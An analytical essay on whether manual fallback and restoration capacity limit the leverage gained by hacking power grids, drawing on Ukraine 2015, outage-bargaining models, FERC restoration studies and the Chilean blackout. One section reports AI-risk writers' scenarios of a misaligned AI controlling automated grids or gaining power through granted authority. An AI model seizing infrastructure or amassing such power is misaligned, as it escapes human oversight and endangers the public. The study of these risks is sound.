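# Manual fallback and restoration as limits on leverage from hacking infrastructure

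## What manual fallback, intrusion and granted authority mean

Power grids, waterworks, pipelines and factories depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. People who break into these systems can switch equipment off remotely. The interruptions they have caused so far have mostly been short, and a common explanation is that staff could still work the equipment by hand. Manual fallback is the ability of people on site to keep equipment running, or to restart it, when automatic or remote control fails or operators no longer trust that control.

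On 23 December 2015, in the first publicly acknowledged blackout from a cyberattack, intruders at three Ukrainian distribution companies opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, a US programme on OT security. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, concluded in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) that the attackers appear to have had access for more than six months beforehand. Some areas lost power for as long as six hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*. Crews ended the outage the same evening. This raises the questions of why the outage was so short after such long preparation, and whether it would be as short at a utility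 with fewer field crews and more software.

### From the control room to the breaker

A breaker is a switch built to interrupt the current in a power line. Suppose a dispatcher wants to take a line out of service for repair. She selects the breaker on a screen in the control room. The screen is part of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which dispatchers use to monitor and operate remote equipment.

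The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the rest of the path. A control server sends the command by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to a field controller at the substation, which drives the mechanism that opens the breaker. The field controller may be a remote terminal unit or a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that controls local equipment such as a pump, valve or turbine. A sensor detects the breaker's new position, and the control server collects the reading when it next polls the site, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example. Control rooms for high-voltage transmission grids also have an energy management system (EMS), which monitors, analyses and balances the grid.

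Protective relays, at the bottom of this chain, detect faults such as short circuits and open breakers to prevent damage. NIST notes that most such devices carry their own programming and can act without the control centre.

A person on site can also act at the bottom of the chain, by switching the substation from automatic to manual and closing the breaker there. *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, from the security training organisation SANS, describes Ukrainian crews doing this. The method works whatever has happened upstream. The intruders had also disabled devices that carried commands into the substations, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Repairing the control-room computers would not have reconnected them to those breakers, but a technician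 at the breaker could close it without that connection.

Manual fallback requires a truck roll, which means sending a crew to a site to do what the control room no longer can. If thirty substations go down, as they did at one of the Ukrainian companies, restoring them may take thirty visits. The speed of recovery then depends on restoration capacity, which is the crews, tools, communications, backup power, spare parts and knowledge available.

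NIST recommends designing OT so that operators can step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which they do more themselves, and then to manual operation with no automation. But some processes are controlled automatically because they require speed and regularity that people cannot reliably provide. For example, nobody can do a relay's job by hand, although a technician can carry out an action that a dispatcher would otherwise command.

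Operators can lose the control room without customers losing power. The analyst who wrote SANS's account had seen many SCADA systems fail with no outage, because a distribution network keeps serving customers until something changes its state, for example by opening a breaker. NIST describes a worse case on the transmission grid, where a failed microwave link leaves operators without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, and the imbalance spreads into a wide blackout. Distribution networks mostly pass power on to customers, whereas a transmission grid needs constant balancing, so crews there may have much less time to work by hand.

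Operators may also have to abandon a control system that still appears to work. CISA advises utilities to plan on the assumption that the system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours, but they had to run their networks without SCADA because it was infected. They were still operating under constraints two months later, when the US team reported its findings.

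### Two meanings of "islanding"

Engineers and security specialists use the term "islanding" differently. An electrical island is a part of the grid that runs on its own generation, disconnected from the rest. Engineers use such islands to restore power after a total blackout. They begin with a blackstart, which means starting a generator without power from the grid, and build outward from there.

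Network isolation means cutting a control system off from outside data networks while the equipment keeps running and the power lines stay connected. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets critical infrastructure operators the goal of isolating their vital operational technology (OT) for three months while maintaining critical services. In joint guidance of 28 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that isolation can contain an incident and give staff a safe setting for rebuilding.

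Electrical islanding and network isolation can each exist without the other. A town can run as an electrical island under a control system with an open internet connection, and an isolated control centre can operate substations on a continental grid. Network isolation also differs from manual operation, because the automation inside the boundary keeps running. Isolation shuts out an intruder who depends on an outside connection, but it also shuts out any cloud service or remote supplier that the operator may have come to rely on.

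### Permission and control

Intrusion is access to a control system without its owner's permission. Granted authority is the owner's permission for a system or supplier to issue commands to equipment. The two can be hard to tell apart on the network. The attack on the Ukrainian companies was an intrusion because nobody at the companies had agreed to it. But the companies believed that the attackers had obtained legitimate credentials beforehand, and the attackers operated the breakers with existing remote administration tools or with remote control software over the companies' private network connections.

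A company that discovers an intruder will try to lock the account and clean the machines. If it has instead authorized a supplier to tune its turbines, it keeps the connection open, and over time it may employ fewer people who could do the tuning themselves.

Authority also comes in degrees. A supplier who logs in for an hour while an operator watches has much less authority than one who can change settings at any time. CISA advises against persistent supplier connections into a control network and recommends that remote access be time-limited and controlled by the operator. An intruder who takes over a supplier's account uses authority that the owner granted to the supplier, so a single incident can involve both intrusion and granted authority.

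Software can also hold authority. Advisory software recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. In closed-loop control, the system acts on equipment without a person approving each action. Engineers use the term for any arrangement in which measurements of the output feed back into the controller, as in a thermostat. Such loops have long existed, but the prospect of machine-learning systems running them is newer.

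American and Australian agencies, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, address that prospect with partners in five other countries in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The US National Security Agency, NSA (2025), announced the guidance on 3 December 2025. It distinguishes passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's usual process for approving changes, from active ones, which directly influence control. It warns that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop and to keep a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual operation.

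These two failsafes differ greatly. A plant that drops from a machine-learning controller to an older fixed program may lose no service and need no extra staff, but that doesn't show whether anyone there could run it by hand. The same agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they would need in a failure. The distinction between advice and control can also become unclear in daily use, because an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds is not really supervising.

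### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about automated infrastructure can now be set out in steps:

1. Disruptions from cyberattacks have been short because staff could run and restore the equipment by hand.
2. Deep automation removes that ability.
3. Whoever then controls the automation can cause a lasting loss.
4. Granted authority therefore matters more than intrusion.

Leverage here means the ability to change another party's decision by threatening to impose or continue a loss. An outage is a weak threat if crews can end it by evening, but it might be a strong one if they cannot end it.

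The sections that follow test each premise separately. Premise 1 is a causal claim that short outages alone do not establish, because the attackers may have wanted only a short outage or may have hit equipment that was easy to restore. Premise 2 is partly a forecast, since a utility that adds automation can either replace its manual controls or keep them. Premise 3 assumes that the owner has no other recourse, such as older automation or a replacement controller.

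Premise 4 does not follow from the other premises. If nobody can work the equipment by hand, an intruder who seizes the automation can also cause a lasting loss, so the first three premises increase the possible harm from intrusion as much as from granted authority. The argument needs a further reason to think that permission gives its holder something a break-in does not.

### An old worry

Power engineers raised the second premise within seventeen days of the attack in Ukraine. In its analysis, published on 9 January 2016, SANS praised the crews for switching quickly to manual mode but warned that a more heavily automated utility might be unable to restore much of its network that way. This was a carefully hedged specialist judgement, not based on a comparison of more and less automated utilities.

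Two months later E-ISAC and SANS added that the three Ukrainian companies had made attractive targets because their networks were automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely at a number of substations. The companies still had enough manual control to recover, but the usual account of an old-fashioned grid saved by its backwardness leaves out the automation that made the attack possible.

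The idea soon reached the US Congress. A bill to study manual and analogue backups for the grid had a Senate committee hearing in 2016 and passed the Senate unanimously in December 2018, but the House did not act on it. Two senators reintroduced it the following month. Their announcement, the Office of Senator Jim Risch's *Risch, King Reintroduce Bill to Protect Energy Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (2019), plainly stated premise 1, that the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology. The bill proposed a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories to test devices that could isolate the most critical systems. The sponsors reasoned that an attacker who has to touch the equipment physically faces a much harder task.

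### Why writers on advanced AI ask the question

Writers on advanced AI have a different reason to study infrastructure. They want to know whether a very capable system, or a state that owns one, could gain decisive power over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to stop all other AI programmes by force, through threats or military action. A six-hour outage falls far short of that, so how long an outage lasts matters a good deal to these writers.

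*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses intrusion, arguing that AI lowers the barrier to attacks on power grids and water systems, which until now have required highly skilled operatives or the resources of a state. Other works mention both intrusion and granted authority. The scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) include AI systems that attack critical infrastructure and AI systems that gain vast resources as people gradually deploy them in the economy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, quotes individual comments that are not findings of the survey. One expert foresees AI agents capable of sustained cyberattacks on infrastructure, and another foresees many narrow systems with jobs such as managing a power grid.

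Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says that automated infrastructure, including electrical grids, seems much easier for a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. Carlsmith, a philosopher, also expects such systems to gain real influence through granted authority, without breaking in. He thinks people will give it to them willingly because the systems will perform well in tests and anyone who refuses to use them will fall behind competitors.

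Carlsmith thinks that a system's success depends on the opposition it meets as well as its capability, and that a world with such systems would probably have much better means of detecting and resisting them. His point about grids also relies on premise 2, because it holds only where crews can no longer run the equipment without the automation.

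## How the length of an outage affects its bargaining value

An outage gives an attacker leverage only if it changes what someone decides. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from making its owner give it up. A strong enough army can seize a hill whatever the defenders want, but to coerce them it has to threaten harm that they expect and can still avoid by giving way. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but making him walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he goes.

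A threat to cut off a city's power works only if the city's leaders expect refusal to be worse for them than concession. They must also believe that the attacker can and will carry out the threat, and that compliance will end it. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, add that the attacker has to say clearly what it wants. They distinguish deterrence, which aims to prevent an action, from compellence, which aims to change behaviour.

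### A simple model of the threat

A short calculation shows where the length of an outage comes in. The loss from an outage is:

loss = customers affected × hours × cost per customer-hour

A threat binds, meaning that the target does better to concede, when:

probability of success × loss > cost of conceding

The probability here is the target's own estimate of how likely the attacker is to cause an outage of the threatened length if the target refuses.

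The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours, so they lost at most 1.35 million customer-hours of power. A 30-day outage for the same customers would total 162 million customer-hours, 120 times that maximum.

Suppose, for illustration, that each customer-hour costs $10, that the target puts the probability of the outage at 50%, and that conceding would cost it $100 million. The expected loss is $6.75 million from the six-hour outage and $810 million from the 30-day one. The expected loss exceeds the cost of conceding if the outage lasts more than about 89 hours. If the target knows that its crews can use manual fallback to restore service within a day, its expected loss is at most $27 million, so it can refuse.

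The political scientist Erik Gartzke made the same point without a model in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He argued that shutting down a power grid could do serious damage, but that the victim would usually repair it quickly, so the threat gives little leverage. He also pointed out that conceding cannot undo past losses. The model therefore counts only the hours of outage still to come. An outage that has ended affects the bargain mainly as evidence that the attacker could cause another, though it also alerts the victim to weaknesses in its defences and makes it angrier.

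### Why a longer threat is harder to believe

The model treats probability and duration as separate, but they are probably linked. An attacker who wants to keep thousands of customers without power for a month has to stay in control of the equipment while the owner's staff try to take it back.

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a theory of why this is hard. He argues that cyber operations depend on secretly exploiting somebody else's system, which forces a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control is the attacker's hold over the system and the effects. A gain in one tends to bring losses in the other two. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and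 Ukraine, and concluded that the trade-off held and limited what they achieved. He chose that conflict because it was long and pitted a leading cyber power against a much weaker opponent, so the constraints should have been easiest to escape there. His evidence still comes from a single conflict, and Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that Maschmeyer left out several key factors when he judged cyber operations to be of limited use.

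If the trade-off holds, threatening a longer outage may gain the attacker little. Suppose the target in the example thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone could keep its customers cut off for 30 days. The expected loss falls to $81 million, which is less than the $100 million cost of conceding, so the target refuses.

Attackers could try to raise the probability by proving what they can do, but Gartzke thinks this usually defeats the purpose. He imagines a foreign power that can disable another country's mobile phone networks at will. The other government may think the threat is a bluff unless the foreign power proves it, but the proof would show the government what to fix. He calls offensive cyber advantages "use and lose" capabilities for this reason. He contrasts them with American stealth aircraft, which stayed dangerous after the United States revealed them in the 1990s because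 countermeasures were slow to arrive. Anonymity causes a related problem, because a government cannot surrender to an attacker it cannot identify, and someone who had no part in an attack could claim it and make demands.

The target also has to believe that giving in will help. Schelling wrote that the prospect of certain death may stun a man but "gives him no choice", because nothing he does will change the outcome. To include this in the model, let the probability count only to the extent that conceding reduces it:

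(probability if the target refuses − probability if it concedes) × loss > cost of conceding

If the target sees a 50% chance of an outage if it refuses and a 30% chance if it concedes, only the 20-point difference counts towards its decision. The outage must then last about 222 hours, or just over nine days, to give the target enough reason to concede, up from less than four days. Lonergan and Poznansky suggest that reassuring the target that conceding will spare it may be the hardest condition to meet. This is likely to be especially hard after an intrusion, because the owner of a control system cannot easily confirm that an intruder has left it.

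### Harm that grows, and attacks that repeat

The cost of an hour without power also changes as an outage goes on. In the first hours, buildings are still warm, tanks still hold water and hospitals run on generators. Later, pipes may freeze, tanks run dry and hospitals need more fuel. If a customer-hour costs $10 for the first two days and $30 after that, the 30-day outage costs 344 times as much as the six-hour one, although it is only 120 times as long.

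The harm from each hour without power can also fall as an outage goes on, because people buy batteries, move in with relatives or leave, and a utility can ration power so that clinics and pumps get it first. Rationing turns one long outage into many shorter ones, and four hours of power a day may be enough to charge a phone, cook and fill a bath. A fixed price per customer-hour therefore probably overstates the harm of rolling cuts compared with a continuous blackout of the same total length.

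An attacker who cannot cause a long outage might instead cause short ones repeatedly. If the attack worked every time, cutting power to the 225,000 customers for six hours a night over 30 nights would total 40.5 million customer-hours, a quarter of the total from a continuous 30-day outage. If the first attack is certain to succeed but each repair halves the chance of success the next night, the expected total never exceeds 2.7 million customer-hours, twice the first night's loss. Repetition helps an attacker who can keep finding new ways in, or whose method still works after the defender has seen it.

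### Short outages timed to a military operation

An outage of a few hours can be very valuable to an attacker with troops ready to move, and Gartzke accepts this. An enemy that cannot communicate, move or resupply is easier to defeat. He compares a cyberattack to First World War artillery barrages, which cleared enemy trenches but still needed infantry to break through. He also imagines Pearl Harbor with bombs that would disable ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks, and argues that Japan would have had little reason to drop them unless it planned to invade afterward.

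Using an outage to slow the defender down is closer to brute force than to coercion, in Schelling's terms, because it works whether or not anyone is frightened. Customer-hours are a poor measure of its effect, which depends on whether the power fails when the defender needs it. If a port cannot load ships for six hours at the start of a war, the consequences may be worse than those of a much longer failure in peacetime. Manual fallback also protects less here, because crews who restore everything by evening may still be too late.

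US intelligence agencies judged in their 2023 threat assessment, which Lonergan and Poznansky quote, that China would almost certainly consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure if it thought war was imminent. The agencies said the aims would be to slow decisions, cause panic and interfere with the deployment of forces. Lonergan and Poznansky doubt that such attacks would coerce the United States, since the attacks might just as easily rally the public. But they warn that China might try anyway because it has few other ways to strike the American homeland, and that the attacks would do real damage even if the coercion failed.

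Timing is a weak point of cyber operations. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) argues that a state wanting to retaliate may have no suitable cyber capability when it wants one, and that the effects are uncertain even when it does. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) concludes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and more urgent, and the goal of an invasion is both. A state can reduce the problem by gaining access years ahead, but it then has to keep that access hidden until it is needed.

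Gartzke also concluded that if an outage gives leverage only when backed by military force, cyberattacks should appeal most to strong states facing weaker ones. They would add to existing military power but do little for a group that has none.

### Russian strikes on Ukraine's grid

Nobody has used a cyberattack to keep a large population without power for weeks. The closest evidence of what concessions such an outage might force comes from Russia's missile and drone strikes on Ukraine, which have done far more damage than any known cyberattack. Fakti.bg's *Russian strikes hit Ukraine’s energy system* (2026) reports that, according to assessments cited by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group, the winter 2025–26 campaign damaged or destroyed around 80% of Ukraine's generating capacity.

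Russia began a new campaign against Ukraine's energy facilities in late September 2026. EMPR's *Russian Drones Massively Attack Energy Facilities in Several Regions, Ukrenergo Says* reported that the Institute for the Study of War believes Russia wants to make life "unbearable" so that Ukraine capitulates. The article also describes a partial copy of what Ukrainian military sources say is the Russian plan, with calculations of how many missiles, drones and bombs Russia would need to cut the main cities off from electricity, heating, water and sewage services.

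Russian strikes have disrupted heating as well as electricity. On 3 November, they partly suspended heat and hot water in Kharkiv, according to UA.News' *Russia launched strikes on energy facilities in ten regions of Ukraine* (2026). A week later, Russian forces hit six major substations in one night, along with a district heating plant in Kryvyi Rih. Damage to large substations can cut supplies in regions far from the strike, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia strikes 6 major power substations, causing outages across Ukraine*.

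The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, counted at least 199 outages in 20 regions between 23 and 29 November. By 23 November, attacks had left about 353,000 households in the Dnipropetrovsk region without power, more than one and a half times the 2015 total. Regional officials said the power alternated between four hours on and eight hours off. A household on that schedule for 30 days would spend 480 hours without power, 80 times as long as the longest cuts in 2015. The Insider's figures are minimums and may become less complete, because a decree of 28 November bars Ukrainian media from reporting damage to the facilities attacked or how long repairs will take.

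The strikes also lack the "use and lose" weakness of hacking, in which a utility can close the gap that let an intruder in. Knowing how a missile destroyed one transformer does not protect the others, which need air defence or physical shields. Repeated attacks also slow repairs. UNN's *Russia attacked energy infrastructure in six regions* reported on 30 November that a second strike on a facility in the Rivne region had injured an energy worker during emergency restoration. Hourly outages were in force across most of the country that day.

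Ukraine had still not surrendered. In the model, this is simply because surrender would be worse for Ukraine than even these losses. Schelling described a similar case, the bombing of London in 1940. It was meant to terrify Londoners, but Churchill's government treated it as a source of inefficiency that made people late for work, and it was not going to change his decisions. Lonergan and Poznansky cite the American bombing of Vietnam and long-running sanctions on North Korea as further failures, and conclude that coercion of every sort often fails.

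Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid are good evidence that a prolonged loss of power does not by itself force a determined country to give up a war. They are weaker evidence about a complete blackout, because crews have kept restoring part of the supply and Ukraine has rationed what remains. The winter campaign was also still under way at the end of November. Because the strikes accompany a ground war, their effect on Ukrainian resolve is hard to separate from that of the fighting.

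The best-known cases of coercion provide the least evidence about small demands. A city that would never accept foreign rule might pay a ransom, drop a regulation or renew a contract to avoid a month without power. In the model, conceding to a small demand does the target less harm, so a shorter outage is enough to make conceding the better choice. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* argues that greater military power encourages states to make riskier demands, which fail more often. The best-known cases, in which powerful states demanded a great deal, may therefore understate what an attacker who demanded less could get from a long outage.

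## How crews restore a grid without remote control

The crews who restored power in Ukraine in 2015 had a fairly easy job because the transmission grid above the affected substations was still live. Customers got their power back once someone closed the right breaker. After a total blackout, closing that breaker doesn't restore power, because the power stations have stopped too. Most of them need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so operators have to begin with the few plants that can start without it, which is called a blackstart.

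Operators normally direct a restoration through SCADA. In 2017 the staff of FERC, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, published a study of how operators would manage without it. FERC staff worked with NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, and its regional organisations. A January 2016 FERC review of nine organisations' restoration plans had recommended the study because parts of SCADA might be unavailable after a large blackout. The attack in Ukraine was a further reason for the study.

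The study team recruited eight grid organisations, read their plans and procedures, and visited each one. The team assumed a blackout that coincides with the loss of SCADA or the energy management system. All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but that it would take longer and need more people in the field.

### From a dead grid to a joined one

Restoration begins with finding out what has failed. Dispatchers normally read much of this off SCADA screens, which show breaker positions and line voltages. They also telephone the power stations, the neighbouring grid operators and the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide region and approves the restoration strategy. The organisations in FERC's study would make these calls whether or not SCADA was working. Without SCADA, however, they lose the detailed readings from equipment across the grid and have to send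 people to check it in person.

Crews therefore set out for the substations that matter most. Some of the eight organisations had chosen in advance those next to large power stations, those where several extra-high-voltage lines meet, and those that connect one area to another. One organisation had planned to keep skilled staff around the clock at "base" substations, inspect others on fixed routes from each base, and visit the rest only for a reason such as storm damage. On arrival, a crew reads the voltages, looks for damaged equipment, notes which relays have operated and checks how much charge remains in the substation's battery.

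Meanwhile, the control centre asks the blackstart plants to start. This step barely depends on SCADA, because the instruction is given by telephone and the plants' own staff do the work. At one organisation, plant staff would begin the start-up even if the call were delayed, but would not connect anything to the grid until the transmission operator told them to.

A blackstart unit first supplies power to other power stations. Operators prepare a cranking path, which is a chain of lines and substations that they separate from the rest of the grid and energise to carry power to the next generators. A dispatcher with SCADA can open and close many of the breakers along the path remotely. Without SCADA, the dispatcher reads the switching steps over the telephone or radio to a crew at each substation, who carry them out and report back. One breaker left closed by mistake may connect the generator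 to far more load than it can supply. Operators check the steps in computer simulations well before a blackout, so they can compare the predicted voltages with those the crews report.

Once more generators are running, operators reconnect customers in blocks. Each block slows the generators slightly until they produce more power, and too large a block can lower the frequency so far that protective relays disconnect them. Equipment that has been off for hours also tends to draw more power than usual when the supply returns, which engineers call cold-load pickup. Without SCADA, the dispatcher can't watch the voltages respond to each block, so the dispatcher, the substation crew and the power station's control room have to talk one another through the change. Most of the eight used a spreadsheet to track the load and spare generation on each electrical island. FERC's list of good practices includes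 keeping a laminated copy in case the computers are down too.

One generator on each island holds the frequency constant by running in isochronous mode, in which its governor continually adjusts its output. Plant staff monitor the frequency and report it by telephone. The study team asked what would happen if a cyberattack disabled that generator's digital controls. The organisations replied that another generator would take over, and that if the whole plant was unusable they would rely on islands growing from other blackstart plants.

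Finally, operators join the islands. Two islands run at slightly different frequencies, and closing a breaker between them at the wrong moment can damage equipment or shut both down. Specially trained staff go to designated substations, wait until the voltages and frequencies match, and close the breaker. All eight organisations do this on site whether or not SCADA is working.

### Radios, paper maps and eight-hour batteries

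Without SCADA, people have to relay grid data by voice, so voice links carry much more than usual. All eight organisations had several kinds of voice link. They used satellite or other wireless systems to reach their reliability coordinators, neighbours and blackstart plants, and most owned the radio systems that connected them to field crews. They wanted control of these links because they expected ordinary mobile networks to be overloaded. Satellite telephones had problems too, since many other people would be using them in the same emergency and the delay on the line makes conversation harder.

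The control room also needs people to make sense of what the crews report. One organisation had a "communicator" who organised the readings for the dispatchers. Others appointed "pinners", who mark the state of each line and breaker on a paper diagram, sometimes with coloured pins. Substation meters generally show amperes, while control centres work in megawatts, so operators keep conversion tables nearby.

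All eight organisations told FERC that they had enough people, although the study gives no crew numbers to check this against. They would not need to staff every substation, and crews would not always have to stay where they were first sent. They planned to bring in line maintenance and construction staff to read meters, so that people qualified to do the switching could move on to other sites. Field staff would mostly work 12-hour shifts, with a limit of 16 hours. Most of the organisations expected traffic to delay crews, and one had arranged helicopters in case the roads became impassable. Many substations have no food, water or toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels may have no power.

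The plans appear to have the least margin in backup power. The organisations' substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight organisations estimated that full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day, even with SCADA. Some had installed permanent generators at every substation on their restoration paths, and several had portable generators and chargers. All had generators at their control centres. One organisation warned that fuel deliveries could fail because a delivery company without electricity may be unable to fill its trucks or even open the garage doors.

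Operators also lose two programs that depend on SCADA data. State estimation calculates the condition of the whole grid from its measurements, and contingency analysis tests whether the grid would survive losing another line or generator. Neither is much use on a dead grid, so losing them matters little at first, but it matters more once the islands have grown and operators want to connect them. One organisation planned to build a separate model that staff could update every few hours from crews' reports, but FERC concluded that manual analysis may become less feasible as restoration proceeds.

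This is one reason operators might deliberately leave the islands apart. If SCADA were still missing late in the restoration, some of the organisations would keep running separate islands so that a new failure would black out a smaller area. They would consider the same precaution after a cyberattack if nobody was sure they had dealt with the cause. Each island would then have to keep its own spare generation, so caution about the attack could delay the return to normal service even if most places had power.

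### How far the eight organisations' confidence can be trusted

The study is good evidence of what experienced operators had planned but weaker evidence of what they could do, because none of them switched off their SCADA and timed the result. The team sought volunteer utilities it considered competent, including some that had been through blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters, so other utilities may be less well prepared. Most of the eight had not practised restoring a grid without SCADA. The few that had still wanted to improve their staffing arrangements and provide security escorts for crews.

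The claim is easier to believe for the steps that people already do on site or by hand. In any restoration, plant staff start blackstart units and hold the frequency on site, and trained crews join the islands by hand, so losing SCADA changes little about those jobs. Switching many breakers and collecting readings from a large area by telephone would be much less familiar, and this is the part of the work that grows with the size of the outage.

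### A model of the crews

A simple calculation shows how much the number of sites can matter:

time = (sites ÷ crews, rounded up) × (travel + switching)

In an illustrative case where 10 crews work in parallel and each visit takes one hour, they finish 30 sites in 3 hours and 300 sites in 30 hours. FERC's participants typically expected a substation battery to last eight hours, and all the batteries start to drain at about the same time. The crews would reach 80 of the 300 substations in eight hours, and the batteries at the other 220 might be flat before anyone arrived.

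The battery powers the relays and usually the breaker controls, so a crew that arrives after it has run down may have to bring a generator before it can do anything else. A crew that arrives early can make the charge last longer by switching off whatever the substation does not need. The operator would need 38 crews to visit all 300 sites within eight hours.

Travel can affect restoration time as much as staffing does. Suppose each one-hour visit consists of 40 minutes of driving and 20 minutes of switching. If the traffic lights are out and the drive takes twice as long, the ten crews need 5 hours to cover the 30 sites instead of 3. Crews may also have to stay behind to watch the voltages. If six of the ten each stay at the first substation they visit, the other four need another 5 hours for the remaining 20 sites, which raises the total from 3 hours to 6, even with normal traffic. With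 300 sites, the total is 74 hours, long enough that the operator also needs relief crews.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because operators could restore some customers before visiting every substation. But it also treats crews as free to work in any order, which is too optimistic. In a real blackout, a crew halfway along a cranking path may have to wait for the generator at the start of that path, and adding crews would not shorten the wait.

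Even so, 30 hours is well short of the roughly 89 hours at which conceding became the better choice in the earlier bargaining example. An attacker relying only on the number of sites would probably have to target an operator with very few crews, or find a way to make the crews repeat their work.

### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

Accidental blackouts give some idea of how long restoration takes. Spain and Portugal lost their grid within seconds in April 2025, and restoration took 12 to 16 hours, according to the International Energy Agency. Connections to France and Morocco supplied power while Spain's own blackstart units were starting, and the agency says these connections significantly sped up restoration.

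If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators can skip part of the slowest stage by energising the first lines from across the border. The Iberian case is therefore better evidence of the value of outside help than of how restoration works without remote control. A blackout in Chile two months earlier is a closer test of the latter, because a large part of the country lost both power and SCADA.

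### Chile in February 2025

At 15:16 on 25 February 2025, relays wrongly opened both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line in northern Chile that was carrying about 1,800 megawatts. The line's owner, InterChile, was trying to restore the relays' communications at the time. The grid split in two. The southern part collapsed within seconds and the northern part after about four minutes. *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), the failure study by the national grid coordinator, the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional, reports that the system lost all 11,066 megawatts of its demand. Operators restored 90% of regulated customers' demand in nine hours and the rest within 24, according to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* by Velar (2025), an engineer at the coordinator.

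The blackout also knocked out SCADA at Transelec, one of the country's largest transmission companies. Transelec explained why in a letter to the coordinator, *Comunicaciones durante el evento ocurrido en el SEN el 25 de febrero* (2025). The batteries for its control building could not carry the load, and the backup generator did not start automatically. Staff started the generator by hand at 15:20. They also tried to restart SCADA at a backup control centre, but a software problem prevented this, and they had to call the manufacturer in the United States. The system was working again at 17:39. Transelec nominally had the same protection as the eight organisations in the American study, all of which had generators at their control centres.

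The failure mattered because Transelec's control centre had to direct the restoration in several zones and manage 86% of the available blackstart capacity there. The coordinator measured the SCADA outage at 2 hours and 21 minutes, although Velar gives it as three hours. Four other companies on the same link lost their signals for just as long. Two mining-sector links were down for the coordinator's entire measurement period, which ended at 08:00 the next morning.

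The coordinator concluded that the restoration plan was delayed mainly by the loss of Transelec's SCADA signals and of voice contact. Staff had to travel to substations, or direct people already there, to do switching that the control room normally does. Transelec denies that this delayed the restoration. It says that its crews were already at the substations and had connected several power stations by local control, that it stayed in contact throughout by mobile and satellite phone, and that the last customers got their power back hours after SCADA returned.

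The timings in *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* support the coordinator's account in several places. In the Tarapacá area, Transelec received the order to prepare its network at 15:44 but did not begin switching until 17:00. Transelec reported at 16:37 that it had opened the breakers needed to start the Rapel hydroelectric plant, but the coordinator could not confirm this until the SCADA signals came back an hour later.

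The clearest example of operators working without full information came at the Charrúa substation in the south. At 18:55 they connected a generator at the El Toro plant to equipment at the substation without knowing whether three breakers were open or closed. The generator's frequency fell to 34.5 hertz, far below the grid's normal 50, and the generator shut down. The coordinator presumes that at least one breaker was closed, so the generator was feeding more than operators intended. A second attempt from El Toro also failed. A third, from another plant, began at 20:09 and succeeded. Transelec's SCADA had been back for more than an hour before the first attempt, so restoring the central system did not immediately restore a full view of the grid.

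Other delays had little to do with SCADA. After the transmission companies had finished their preparations, operators tried eight more times to connect generators at Rapel and failed each time. Generators at the Pehuenche plant shut down four times, although the operators had followed the plan and tried different loads. The Pilmaiquén plant shut down four times in 21 minutes because one company energised a line before its neighbour had finished separating the network. A faulty breaker belonging to a third company, Alfa Transmisora, blocked the planned restoration from the Colbún plant until 18:59.

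The coordinator graded 38 blackstart units or groups of units. Only 18 started on time and supplied customers. Another 15 were late or failed at least once, and five never connected successfully. Companies that were ready had to wait for power. Chilquinta, which runs the network on part of the central coast, was ready at 16:37, but power did not reach its area until 20:01. The coordinator tried to import electricity from Argentina at 17:09, but the connection proved unworkable and operators reversed the switching two hours later.

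The loss of SCADA therefore very probably slowed the restoration, mostly in the first few hours, but the record does not show by how much. Transelec's point that full recovery came long after 17:39 is not a strong defence, because a delay in preparing the first lines delays everything that depends on them. But more than half of the blackstart units performed poorly, so Chile's restoration would probably have been slow even if SCADA had kept working everywhere. Alfa Transmisora also took 56 minutes after receiving the order to begin its preparations in one southern area, though it is not on the coordinator's list of significant SCADA outages.

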